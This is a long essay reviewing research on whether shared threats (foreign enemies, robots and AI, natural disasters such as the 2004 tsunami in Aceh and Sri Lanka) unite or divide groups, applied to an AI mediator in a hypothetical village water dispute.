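Perhaps only Republicans reacted because more of them saw the other party as a threat. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 36% of Republicans called the Democrats a threat to the nation's well-being, while 27% of Democrats said the same of Republicans. After Suleimani's death, prominent Republicans accused Democrats of mourning an enemy general. Jahani and colleagues also cite an experiment by the political scientist Klar, in which reminding Republican and Democratic women that they were all women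 increased the bias between them, apparently because the two sides had different ideas of what being a woman involves. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) found that American partisans who felt more threatened by the other party attributed worse motives to it, while their view of their own party did not vary with how threatened they felt. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that if a foreign threat makes domestic opponents look dangerous too, partisans might attribute worse motives to them.

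Flade and colleagues had a similar thought about people whom others might associate with the enemy. For one supplementary study, they predicted that talk of Islamist terrorism would make people distinguish less between black and white faces but more between white and Arab ones.

The explanation remains unproven, because nobody asked the Republicans whether they thought Democrats sympathised with Iran. The article also named Russia, and in 2019 Democrats accused a Republican president of being too close to Moscow. If suspicions of collusion caused the backfire, Democrats who read the article should also have had reason to turn against Republicans, but any such effect was too small to detect. Perhaps Republicans react more strongly to threats against the nation, as Jahani and colleagues suggest, but in that case suspicion alone does not explain the result.

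Fear for oneself is another possible explanation. Weisel and Zultan separated threats to a group from threats to its members in a game between two teams of three. Each player could keep some money or contribute it, which helped their own team and cost the other team money. Some players read a team version of the instructions, in which earnings depended on which team contributed more in total. Others read an individual version, in which each contribution by an opponent lowered the player's own earnings. The sums at stake were the same in both. Among cooperative-minded players who read the team version, contributions rose from 33% in a game without an opposing team to 55% in a game with one. Among players who read the individual version, contributions fell from 61% to 31%.

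This does not explain the Republicans' behaviour very well. An article about plots against American military and political interests describes a threat to the country rather than to the reader personally, so on Weisel and Zultan's principle it should have made people more helpful. But the principle leaves open who belongs to the group. A Republican who feels more American, but does not quite count Democrats as Americans, can follow the principle and still ignore the Democrat's estimate. The players in the game could not decide who belonged to their group, because the experimenters had told them who was on their team. In a later version, half of the groups could also chat before deciding. Talk of helping their own side went with higher contributions, but talk of harming or beating the other side did not. This gives a mediator some reason to doubt that anger at the bottling company will lead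 people to cooperate.

### Security threats and American unity

In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick used three approaches to study whether foreign threats unite Americans, a question that one article and one guessing task cannot settle.

Myrick first analysed what members of Congress said about countries that had at some time triggered a security crisis for the United States. There is some evidence that, in earlier periods, the parties talked about an adversary in more similar terms during a crisis with it. That pattern has since disappeared, and many recent crises coincide with more partisan language. In the second study, which used polls on the president's performance, crises narrowed the gap between the parties' ratings, but the effect faded quickly. The approach of an election and the level of conflict among politicians each explained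 far more of the gap.

In the third study, a survey experiment, 2,500 American adults read intelligence reports about the threat from China. Republicans' and Democrats' views of China moved closer together when non-partisan experts delivered the information, but further apart when the same information came with a cue from partisan politicians. Neither version made the two parties dislike each other less.

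An AI mediator that both sides regard as neutral would be in the position of the non-partisan experts. Myrick's result suggests that it could get the villages to agree about the danger, which is useful, but that it should not expect them to feel warmer towards each other. If one village comes to think the mediator favours the other, the warning may also widen their disagreement about the danger.

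Yeung and Xu, in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, repeated the China experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and a larger set of measures. Participants read the warning attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or non-partisan experts, or read no warning. This time the source hardly mattered. All three versions raised support in both parties for tougher policies towards China, such as higher military spending and less trade, and views did not split further along party lines. But dislike of the other party did not fall on any of four measures, which included trust in the other party and willingness to associate with its supporters.

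Yeung and Xu think the results differ because of when the experiments were run. By 2023, most politicians in both parties described China as a threat, so warning about it no longer identified the speaker with one side. If they are right, the backfire in Jahani's experiment may depend on whether the two sides already agree about the enemy. In 2019 they did not agree about Iran or Russia. There seems to be no direct replication of that experiment, and Yeung and Xu did not measure learning, so their study neither confirms nor refutes it. In both China experiments, foreign threats left partisan dislike roughly unchanged.

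### What worked without an enemy

Partisan dislike can be reduced, so the failure of foreign threats to reduce it needs another explanation. Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tested 25 short interventions on about 32,000 Americans, and many of the interventions reduced animosity. The most effective ones introduced participants to likeable, relatable people with different political beliefs or emphasised an identity that both parties share, neither of which requires a common enemy.

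The same project tested something like a shared danger, the collapse of American democracy. Highlighting that danger was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices, but other interventions did more to reduce animosity. A well-chosen danger can apparently make people more careful about what they are willing to do to their opponents, even if it is a poor way to make them like those opponents. An AI mediator might reasonably care more about restraint than liking, since an agreement on pumping depends on restraint.

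The better evidence favours introducing people from the two sides to each other as a way to increase warmth. The mediator could have a farmer from each village describe a bad year, or ask who has cousins on the other side. This requires no deception and gives nobody a new opponent. Sherif would have doubted it, because the groups at Robbers Cave had food fights when they were brought together, but participants in the megastudy met their opponents on a screen, where they couldn't fight physically.

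### When a common enemy unites and when it divides

The relationship between the two sides before the threat seems to matter a good deal. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) attributes the divergent effects of common threats to existing relations between groups. A hostile relationship probably does the most damage when the threat is an enemy with whom the other side could be conspiring. The threat in the Israeli study was cancer, which neither group could be accused of conspiring with. That may be why it weakened the sorting even though the two groups are in one of the world's most bitter conflicts.

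In the aquifer dispute, the mediator should find out whether either village has had dealings with the bottling company before anyone mentions it. If one village head has met its agents, or a few families stand to gain from selling, an accurate warning about the company is also an accusation against the neighbours. The register of water rights would show the application but not the rumours. The mediator could ask each village privately what it has heard about the company. If each suspects the other, the mediator should not lead with the company as the shared threat.

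Warning of a hazard rather than an enemy removes the suspicion of collusion, but the warning can still do harm. Unlike the Israeli study, *When Fear Breeds Division* (2025) links threat to more negative attitudes towards people with opposing opinions. In one of its studies the threat was nuclear contamination, which isn't tied to any side of an argument. A survey in the same series traced the link through people's sense of personal control. That is another reason to pair the warning about the wells with joint work such as metering, which would give the villagers something they can do.

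Invoking a hazard may be more honest than invoking an enemy, but less effective. In a game described in Barclay and Benard (2020), *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, players contributed to a common fund and cooperated more when the threat to their group was other people than when it was not. That is presumably why politicians invoke enemies, though doing so is also more likely to go wrong.

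Whether a common threat promotes cooperation also depends on what it endangers, and the aquifer is an unfavorable case. In *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, Miao, Liu and colleagues ran three studies with 840 participants and found that groups cooperate more against a common threat to their safety but less against one to their resources. In *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat*, Miao and colleagues found that pandemics and earthquakes promoted cooperation between groups when people did not think resources were scarce. A failing aquifer threatens a scarce resource that the villages are already fighting over. The mediator can truthfully present this as a threat to safety, because children in both villages will have nothing safe to drink if the wells fail, but it can't truthfully say that water is plentiful in the meantime.

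## Robots and AI as the shared threat

Robots seem a safer common enemy than Iran or Russia because neither side in a human conflict can accuse the other of belonging to the threatening group. If thinking about machines made people of different races and religions feel closer, a mediator could unite them without setting anyone against other people. One set of experiments found roughly this effect, but other research on automation found the opposite. An AI mediator would also have the problem of warning people about machines like itself.

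### Six studies of robots and prejudice

The evidence for optimism comes from *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* by Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020). The abstract reports 3,312 participants in six studies, but the samples in the article add up to 3,022. The studies mostly asked about immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation. Participants said how anxious these groups made them, whether they would refuse to live near people from these groups, or how they would feel about a member marrying their child, running their company or operating on them.

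| Study | Participants | Robot group | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Everyone rated their anxiety about robots and about other people | None | More anxiety about robots went with less prejudice (correlations of -0.16 to -0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | Read that robots are taking human jobs | Read that robots are a fad | Prejudice lower by 0.19 to 0.22 standard deviations |
| 3 | 599 | Rated a humanoid robot as well as four human groups | Rated only the human groups | Human groups scored 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
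| 4 | 729 | Shared out bonuses among humans and robots | Shared out bonuses among humans | Gap between white and Black workers of $1.29, against $4.67 |
| 5 | 583 | Wrote about the growing robot workforce | Wrote about an anxious moment or about breakfast | Identified with one more human group, but no overall change in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Read that robots may soon marry people, take jobs and run for office | Read neutral instructions | Human groups scored 5.2 points higher on a 100-point scale |

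The pooled effect is about 0.26 standard deviations, which is small, and it was similar across income and political groups.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the effect to panhumanism, a feeling of closeness to all other humans. This is the common ingroup identity model with humanity as the larger group. A Christian and a Muslim, for example, are both flesh and blood, unlike a robot. Study 5 measured panhumanism by having participants sort 13 labels, such as "Muslims", "immigrants" and "you", into two boxes, and counting how many groups each person put with "you". In Study 6, participants chose among pairs of circles representing themselves and humanity, with each pair overlapping to a different degree. Thinking about robots raised scores on both measures, and people with higher scores were less prejudiced.

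The second half of that chain is only a correlation. Tolerant people presumably put more groups in their own box whether or not they have been thinking about robots. In Study 5, participants identified with more groups but were no less prejudiced than those in the comparison conditions, which is a reason to be cautious about using the effect. Jackson and colleagues suspect that this result was due to chance, or that the sorting task was so absorbing that it overrode the essay's effect.

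Some of the other results have simpler explanations. Study 2 had no neutral comparison, so the article calling robots a fad may have raised prejudice, rather than the other article lowering it. Two of its three differences were barely statistically significant, and the third fell short. In Study 3, participants who had just imagined a humanoid robot as a son-in-law may have rated a human of another religion more generously only because the robot seemed worse. In Study 6, participants read instructions to consider how they might feel "about other humans" if robots became more common, which came close to suggesting the expected answer.

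Study 4 is harder to dismiss. Participants acted as treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 among 30 members, whom they saw one at a time with a photograph and a job title. The instructions didn't mention prejudice. Among white participants, the pay gap between white and minority workers was $4.37 when all the workers were human and $1.50 when about a quarter were robots. But the money was imaginary, and the robots weren't presented as a threat. The instructions described them as living and working beside humans with roughly equal status.

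The best of the six studies isn't about a shared threat. Jackson and colleagues accept this, and in a commentary republished by the University of Alberta they write that robots "did not need to be framed as a threat", though they then compare robots with the alien invaders in *Independence Day*. If they are right, a mediator could mention robots without frightening anyone and still get whatever benefit there is.

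### Automation, immigrants and helping

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In seven of the studies, which used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who thought automation was bad for workers also tended to view immigrants more negatively. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, this link remained after adjusting for political ideology and worries about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and offshoring. Four more studies linked concern about automation to support for tighter immigration policy. People who worried about automation saw immigrants both as rivals for resources and as a threat to their group's values.

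The last study, an experiment, is the most relevant to mediators. Participants imagined a company that was laying off staff to cut costs. Some were told the company was restructuring, and others that it was adopting technology that would automate many of the workers' tasks. They then decided what percentage of each kind of worker to lay off. Participants told about automation laid off a greater percentage of immigrants than those told about restructuring.

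Perceiving robots as a threat also makes people less willing to help others, according to *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025). Two of its eight studies used European surveys of about 27,000 people each, but one of these is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. It measured generosity with a national index, so its 27,901 respondents shared 28 country-level scores. The team's experiments in China are more informative. An earlier version of the article, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (2024), describes them in detail.

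In one experiment, 400 people read either that robots would take human jobs or that robots were a passing fad, in articles modelled on those in Jackson's Study 2. Each participant then named a person from a group they belonged to, or from one they did not, and rated how much it mattered to help that person. Participants who had read about robots taking jobs cared less about helping someone from another group, with an average rating of 3.76 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale (about 0.3 standard deviations). The article made no difference to how much they cared about helping someone from their own group.

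Another experiment measured behaviour. 161 university students wrote about either the threats robots pose or the ways robots might assist people, then wrote a letter of encouragement to children in poor, remote areas. Letters from the students who had written about threats were 41% shorter on average. Letter length varied greatly between students, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Xu and colleagues attribute their results to collective anxiety, a worry about the future of humanity as a whole. They also tested panhumanism, using overlapping circles as Jackson's team had, and found that it did not explain the effect. But their experiments share a flaw with Jackson's Study 2. The comparison groups read, watched or wrote something reassuring about robots, so it is unclear whether the threat made people less helpful or the reassurance made them more helpful.

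### Why the findings conflict

Whether a study was a survey or an experiment does not explain why some found hostility and others found tolerance. The layoff-scenario experiment and the Chinese experiments found hostility, and Jackson's Study 1, a survey, found tolerance. If only the surveys had found hostility, the reason might have been that nervous people worry about both machines and foreigners.

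The difference in analysis may still explain why the surveys conflict. Before fitting the regressions in Study 1, Jackson's team subtracted each participant's average answer from each of their answers, to correct for people who give high ratings to everything. This also removes much of a person's general tendency to worry from the data, and it lowers correlations because anyone who rates robots above their own average must rate something else below it.

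Xu and colleagues suggest that robots may bring people together when they are merely present and divide them when they are threatening. That fits Jackson's Study 4, in which the robot neighbours were harmless. It does not fit Study 2, in which an article about robots taking jobs seemed to lower prejudice. In an experiment in China, a similar pair of articles had the opposite effect on helping. Besides the difference in country, Study 2 measured attitudes to whole categories of people, while the Chinese experiment measured willingness to help one named person. Using both measures in both countries would show which difference matters.

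Jackson and colleagues also suggest that it matters how people picture automation. A humanoid robot in a factory can seem almost like a member of a rival group, which lets people feel human by comparison, while a self-checkout counter just means fewer jobs. The layoff scenario fits this well, because it described new technology but no robots. But Xu and colleagues also showed 270 people videos of robots that either walked, opened doors, carried boxes and held conversations, or failed at such tasks. Those who watched the capable robots scored lower on general willingness to help, at 5.20 against 5.44 on a seven-point scale, so seeing a vivid robot is evidently not enough to make people kinder.

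People may turn on immigrants even when they know that machines took the jobs. *Misattributed blame* (Wu, 2021) used a national survey from the 2016 American election and found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to favour immigration restrictions and oppose free trade agreements. In three studies reported in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether information would change such views. Participants who saw evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs did not change their minds about immigration or trade. The people in the layoff scenario also knew that technology was behind the cuts, and they still chose more immigrants to lay off.

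Scarcity explains somewhat more, because participants in Jackson's studies lost nothing by being tolerant. They filled in ratings or gave out imaginary bonuses that everyone could share, whereas in the layoff scenario somebody had to lose a job. Miao and colleagues' finding that common threats increase cooperation less when resources seem scarce fits this explanation. But scarcity doesn't obviously explain the shorter letters to poor children.

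A mediator who invokes the threat of automation could worsen a conflict over jobs. Suppose local and immigrant workers at a warehouse are fighting over shifts. If the mediator tells them that automation will soon take half the jobs, they may identify more with each other as humans, but each side also has a strong reason to secure the remaining jobs for itself.

### From robots to conversational AI

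Most of this research concerns machines with bodies, and the newer work only partly covers AI without them. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three further experiments by Feng Yu's team, with 270, 400 and 458 Chinese participants. Reading that robots might take over human jobs lowered people's sense of control over their lives, and people who felt less in control more strongly preferred strict social hierarchies. The threat no longer had this effect when participants first wrote about a time they had been in control, or when they read an essay describing a society with laws that could cope with AI. Yu acknowledges that the participants may have been thinking of AI and robots as one thing, and that people in less hierarchical cultures might react differently.

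None of these experiments involved a negotiation. In a negotiation, a warning that makes the weaker party want a clear hierarchy might lead it to accept worse terms from the stronger party. The mediator might then count the warning as a success because the parties settled.

Jackson's explanation also depends on people seeing the machine as clearly different from themselves. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which an emotional, dancing robot with roughly human abilities led participants to see other people as less human. The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities. A mediator that converses fluently and seems to understand how everyone feels may be more like the first robot than the second. If so, its presence would not strengthen panhumanism and might weaken it.

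AI systems can also reduce prejudice without presenting machines as the enemy. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, 1,108 American adults talked with a language model about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversations used deep canvassing, a method that encourages people to take another person's perspective. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) studies common identity by comparing how different chatbot descriptions of the relation between groups affect people's willingness to help immigrants. Both approaches seem more promising than fear of automation.

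### When the mediator is an AI

In a variant of the aquifer dispute, the company seeking the villages' water rights is a data centre operator that wants the water for cooling, rather than a bottler. The application is in the public register, so a warning about it would be true. But the mediator runs in data centres, and its maker might be this operator's customer, competitor or owner.

The conflict of interest can bias the mediator toward silence or toward warning. Saying nothing about the application would protect a company that the mediator's maker depends on, while warning about it could hurt a rival. Broader warnings about AI aren't neutral either, because describing AI as dangerous also advertises its power, and may build support for rules that a large developer can afford to follow and a small one can't. A human mediator who owned shares in the company would know about them and could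 step aside. An AI mediator may have no information about its maker's contracts, and the villagers can't tell whether its training has biased how it talks about AI.

Before an AI mediator names AI as a danger, it should tell both villages, in the same words and at the same time:

- that it is an AI system, which company made it and who is paying for the mediation;
- whether the maker or the payer has a stake in the danger it is describing, or that it does not know;
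- whether one of the parties raised the subject or the mediator did;
- where the villagers can check the claim without relying on the mediator or its maker.

The second item is the hardest to get right, because the system can only disclose what someone has told it. Whoever sets up the mediation should ask the system's maker in writing about any dealings with the applicant. If there are any, disclosure is not enough, and a person or another company's system should handle that part of the talks. The system should disclose the first item at the start of the mediation. Villagers who work out halfway through who built the mediator will go back over everything it has told them, much as the boys at the 1953 camp began to suspect the staff were behind everything.

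Honest disclosure makes the mediator an easier target. *A moral Turing test*, which examines how people judge moral reasoning by language models, argues that merely sorting sources into "human" and "AI" can be enough to make people favour the human side, and that stories about AI replacing people strengthen this bias. *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* points to films such as *The Terminator* as one source of prejudice against AI. A mediator that warns the villages about AI adds another such story, and the villagers could turn their prejudice on the mediator because it is the nearest AI.

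The villages might unite to throw out the mediator, but Simmel's account of alliances suggests that their unity would end soon after the mediator had gone. They might also reject the hydrological surveys, although the wells really are failing. A hydrologist whom both villages trust should therefore present the surveys, so that the villages can still trust the warning if they reject the mediator. How likely they are to turn on the mediator is a guess, since the research on bias against AI did not involve people settling a dispute.

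The mediator should still mention the data centre, because the application bears directly on the water. It has much less reason to bring up AI in an unrelated dispute. The experiments suggest that doing so would improve attitudes slightly at best, and the mediator would lose some credibility.

### AI danger and rival states

Appeals to AI danger have so far produced little binding cooperation between rival states. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025 China signed the general, non-binding closing statement of the AI summit in Paris, but the United States declined. That August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can limit what states build. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris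 Call, a declaration on AI safety, in November 2026. One reason is probably that AI, unlike an asteroid, is part of the rivalry itself. Each government has reason to fear the other's AI as well as AI in general, so a warning meant to encourage cooperation can also lead a government to build faster.

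## The 2004 tsunami and the wars in Aceh and Sri Lanka

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean that left some 226,000 people dead or missing, according to South Asia Hand's *Making Peace When Disaster Strikes*. The tsunami was a purer shared hazard than AI because no one made it, and it struck two places in civil war on the same day. In Aceh, the Indonesian province nearest the earthquake, the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement within eight months, but in Sri Lanka the two sides gradually returned to war.

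### Aceh before and after the wave

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had been fighting for independence since 1976, in a war that had killed almost 15,000 people by most estimates. A 2002 truce broke down the next year. The government then imposed a state of emergency and barred nearly all outsiders from the province. Enia's *Peace in its Wake?* describes hardly any diplomacy between then and the tsunami.

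*Armed Separatism and the 2004 Tsunami in Aceh* (Waizenegger, 2007), which draws on 61 interviews, reports that Indonesia's vice-president, Jusuf Kalla, had started confidential talks during 2004. Four days before the tsunami, Kalla and a Finnish businessman, Juha Christensen, invited Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, to facilitate negotiations. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had lost up to a quarter of its fighters in two years, and some of its commanders were eager for a way out of the war.

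The tsunami killed at least 130,000 people in Aceh. GAM declared a ceasefire the next day. The head of the armed forces indicated that the military would do the same, but senior officers in Aceh insisted that raids would continue. The killing increased at first, even though people now cite this war as the great success of disaster diplomacy. In January the army announced that it had killed 208 rebels since the tsunami, compared with about 115 a month before it. GAM replied that most of the dead were unarmed civilians.

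The two sides also fought over the relief effort. GAM rebels came down from the mountains to bury the dead and build shelters and first-aid posts. The army accused them of attacking supply convoys and kept the aid under its own control, and GAM never got to distribute any of it. Waizenegger adds that the army delayed or diverted supplies and charged "taxes" on transport, and that more aid agencies complained about the army than about GAM.

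The disaster did change Indonesians' views on military action in Aceh. A year earlier, half of them had supported some form of military intervention there. After the tsunami, the leading television news channel covered the province round the clock for 40 days under the title "Indonesia is Weeping", and opposition to a military solution became widespread. Many Acehnese took the tsunami as God's reminder to return to the right path. Foreign aid workers entered the province in large numbers after the army had sealed it off, and their presence made it harder for either side to fight or abuse civilians unseen.

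### Ahtisaari in Helsinki

Official talks began in Helsinki a month after the tsunami. The first round dealt mostly with urgent relief, and the second, in late February, with a peace process. Between the rounds, GAM set aside its demand for independence. Waizenegger writes that Ahtisaari had supposedly made this an indirect condition of further talks. GAM instead proposed "self-government", a status between independence and the "special autonomy" the government was offering. European Union officials proposed a monitoring mission, which mattered because GAM did not trust monitors from South-East Asian countries alone.

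President Yudhoyono had already offered amnesty, autonomy and economic concessions while campaigning in September 2004, before the tsunami, and GAM had turned them down.

The parties signed the agreement on 15 August 2005. GAM agreed to hand in 840 weapons and disband its forces, in return for which the government agreed to withdraw troops, grant an amnesty, allow local political parties and leave the province 70% of the revenue from its natural resources. Both sides declared that "only the peaceful settlement of the conflict will enable the rebuilding of Aceh", and GAM gained seats on the reconstruction commission. Rebuilding had become a superordinate goal in Sherif's sense. Parliament later weakened some of the terms, including the revenue share, but GAM did not resume fighting, and its spokesman won the election for governor in December 2006.

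Neither Enia nor Waizenegger describes Ahtisaari using the tsunami to frighten or shame the parties, who already knew about it. In Waizenegger's account, he pushed them hardest on independence. An AI mediator that invokes a falling aquifer has a harder task, because the villagers have not yet seen the disaster.

### Sri Lanka's joint aid plan

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, had fought Sri Lanka's Sinhalese-led government since the early 1980s, in a war that had killed more than 60,000 people. Norway brokered a ceasefire in 2002. Talks broke down in 2003, and the ceasefire was failing when the tsunami struck. The tsunami killed about 31,000 Sri Lankans, more than 9,000 of them in areas the Tigers held.

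President Chandrika Kumaratunga appealed to the shared danger. "Nature has treated us all equally," she told a national mourning service. "Can't we treat each other likewise?" The Tigers were already complaining that the government was keeping aid from Tamil areas. When she invited them to join a disaster task force, their political head called it "a propaganda trick". Her appeal to a common fate had only drawn attention to what Tamils saw as the government's unequal sharing of relief.

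Unlike GAM, the Tigers had a working administration, with taxes, police and courts. They wanted aid for their areas sent directly to them. The government could not agree to this without seeming to recognise them, and the United States and Britain considered them terrorists. In the days after the disaster, the government even refused to let the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, visit the north-east.

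By May 2005 the government was ready to compromise. At the end of June the two sides agreed on the Post-Tsunami Operational Management Structures (P-TOMS). Under this plan, committees of Tigers, officials and Muslims would recommend and monitor projects in the affected areas. It gave the Tigers a bigger say over more than $3 billion in aid.

The government's deal with the Tigers lasted a few weeks. A Sinhalese nationalist party left the governing coalition in protest and petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that a deal with a terrorist organisation was unconstitutional. The court suspended the plan in July, and the government did little to revive it. In August an assassin killed the foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar, a Tamil whom supporters of the Tigers had denounced as a traitor. The government blamed the Tigers, who denied it. Norwegian monitors counted 190 killings between February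 and October 2005, compared with 60 in all of 2004. Mahinda Rajapakse, who was elected president that November, thought earlier negotiators had conceded too much, and the Tigers' leader threatened to return to war within a year unless there was a settlement. Rajasingham Senanayake (2009) writes in *International Aid, Peace-building and Conflict* that foreign aid helped sustain a state of "no-war, no-peace" until the government won by force.

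P-TOMS was the kind of joint work Sherif would have recommended, and the leaders of both sides had accepted it. It failed because people outside the deal could block it. Before an AI mediator proposes that the two villages run a metering committee together, it should find out who else could block the committee, such as a district council or a landowner with a private well.

### Why only one of the wars ended

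Enia explains the difference by bargaining strength. A group that provides food and shelter after a disaster shows that it can govern. The Indonesian army prevented GAM from doing this, which made GAM's claim to run Aceh look weak, and GAM's leaders settled for less. The Tigers ran relief fairly well and won a concession over aid, so they concluded that they could win more by pushing harder. If Enia is right, the tsunami brought peace to Aceh by strengthening the government's bargaining position against GAM, and goodwill contributed little.

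Enia's explanation is open to doubt. Waizenegger thinks the tsunami strengthened GAM politically and gave it international legitimacy, although the war had left it weak militarily. GAM's leaders also gave up on full independence within two months of the tsunami, which left very little time for a poor relief effort to discredit them and suggests that they were already close to settling. Enia acknowledges that two cases cannot test the theory.

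*Peace in the wake of disaster?* (Le Billon and Waizenegger, 2007) gives more weight to geography, particularly to how the tsunami reshaped "governable spaces", roughly the areas where an authority can exercise control. The aid effort fits this explanation. In Aceh, relief workers opened up a province that the army had closed. In Sri Lanka, the Tigers already governed territory, so every delivery raised the question of whose territory it was. An account of Aceh's reconstruction published by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, points out that the tsunami also hit southern Thailand, which had its own separatist conflict, but brought no peace dividend there.

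Money probably helped in Aceh too. Donors pledged an estimated $8.8 billion for reconstruction that would cost about $7 billion, so the two sides, unlike the two villages, were negotiating over a growing sum rather than a shrinking one.

Enia's argument matters for mediators even if it is only partly right. Outsiders who help after a disaster change the parties' bargaining strength whether they mean to or not, and a warning can do the same. Suppose one village's well is much deeper than another's. If a mediator truthfully announces that the water level is falling, both villages learn that the one with the deeper well can wait to make a deal and the other can't. The mediator should work out who gains from the warning before giving it.

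### Talks that had already begun

The idea that disasters can bring enemies together is known as disaster diplomacy, and its main researcher, Ilan Kelman, is sceptical of it. In the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Disaster diplomacy in Aceh*, Kelman and Jean-Christophe Gaillard conclude that disasters and relief work often speed up diplomacy but rarely create it. Over the longer term, things like distrust or a change of leader matter more.

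Contacts in Aceh began before the tsunami, according to both Waizenegger and Kelman and Gaillard, although their accounts differ on the date. Kelman and Gaillard date the start of the secret talks to 24 December 2004. Greece and Turkey had also started talks months before the 1999 earthquakes that journalists credited with reconciling them. When governments don't want to talk, they may also refuse each other's help after a disaster. Cuba turned down American help during a drought in 1998, and the United States did not accept Cuban help after Hurricane Katrina. Iran declined an American relief mission after the 2003 Bam earthquake, which had killed more than 25,000 people. *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?*, a later summary by E-International Relations, concludes more firmly that disasters help diplomacy only in the short term and only where some other basis for it already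 exists.

Sri Lanka shows that an earlier peace process is not enough. It had a ceasefire and an experienced Norwegian mediator, which looked like more than Aceh had. But the process was already failing, and the tsunami did not reverse that. Waizenegger's version of the rule, that disasters tend to accelerate existing political trends, fits both countries better. But it is easy to apply in hindsight, when the direction of those trends is known.

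The villages' talks have collapsed twice. On the evidence from Aceh and Sri Lanka, a warning about the wells is more likely to help if the mediator first gets the villages talking about something else and gives the warning once they are making progress. An earlier warning might become another thing to quarrel over.

Opinions differ somewhat on how closely to tie relief to peace. *Can Natural Disasters Precipitate Peace?*, a policy brief on Indonesia and Sri Lanka, stresses the role of active mediators and recommends keeping negotiations over relief separate from the peace talks. P-TOMS supports that advice, because it began as a plan for distributing aid and turned into a dispute about sovereignty. But the Helsinki talks, which opened with relief and moved on to peace, succeeded.

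### What the statistics show

Statistical studies disagree about whether disasters make civil conflict more or less likely. *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict* (Nel and Righarts, 2008) used data on 187 political units from 1950 to 2000 and found that disasters significantly raise the risk. The increase was concentrated in poor and middle-income countries with considerable inequality, slow growth and governments that were neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. *Don't Blame the Weather!* (Slettebak, 2012) found that storms, floods, droughts and other climate-related disasters were associated with a lower risk of civil war. Slettebak compared nearly 8,000 disasters with the conflicts that broke out in the same year or the next, according to Science Norway. *Climate-Related Natural Disasters, Economic Growth, and Armed Civil Conflict* found that such disasters considerably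 reduce economic growth but do not make conflict more likely.

Nel and Righarts included earthquakes, volcanoes and epidemics, and Slettebak did not, which explains some of the disagreement. It can't be the whole explanation, because Nel and Righarts also found a high risk after sudden climate-related disasters. Slettebak also started from a model that included other known causes of civil war, which matters because countries with bad governments and poor housing tend to suffer more from both disasters and wars. *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* (2020) may reconcile some of the findings. It reports that disasters raise the risk only in populous, less developed countries that exclude some ethnic groups from power.

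These studies are about how wars start, but a mediator needs to know what happens to a conflict already under way. *Rise or Recede?* (Ide, 2023) followed 21 armed conflicts through major climate-related disasters. Six escalated, seven calmed down and eight did not change. Ide's book on 36 conflicts, reviewed in *Ethics & International Affairs*, found that disasters affected half of them, with escalation and de-escalation equally common. A mediator who knew only that a disaster had struck both sides could not predict whether the conflict would escalate, calm down or stay the same.

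Aleksandra Egorova and Cullen Hendrix reached a more pessimistic result in *Do Natural Disasters Provide Opportunities for Conflict Resolution?* (2016), a brief from the University of Denver's Korbel School. The more sudden disasters a country suffered in a year, the less likely its civil war was to end that year. One possible reason is that floods and storms wreck roads and railways, which armies need more than guerrillas do. They also found that wars were less likely to end in rainy years and more likely to end in dry ones, perhaps because a good harvest feeds the rebels. If so, drought shortens wars by leaving people too hungry to fight, and no one would want a mediator to end a war that way. Egorova and Hendrix call their findings preliminary, and because the findings are averages, they allow for exceptions like Aceh.

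### Attackers under stress

A laboratory experiment can isolate how people respond when their surroundings become unreliable. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann (2022) set three attackers against three defenders. Each player received 20 units of money per round and chose how much to put into their group's fighting fund. Contributions were not returned. If the attackers' fund was larger, they took everything the defenders had kept. Otherwise, all players kept what they had not contributed.

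The researchers then added the hazard, which in some rounds gave players a 40% chance of losing whatever they had kept, much as a farmer might lose a crop. In the first experiment, with 210 participants, attackers who faced this risk raised their contributions from 7.8 to 11.0 units on average. They also coordinated better and won 75.8% of rounds, up from 39.2%. Defenders facing the risk hardly changed what they spent. Winning did not make the attackers richer, because so much money went into fighting.

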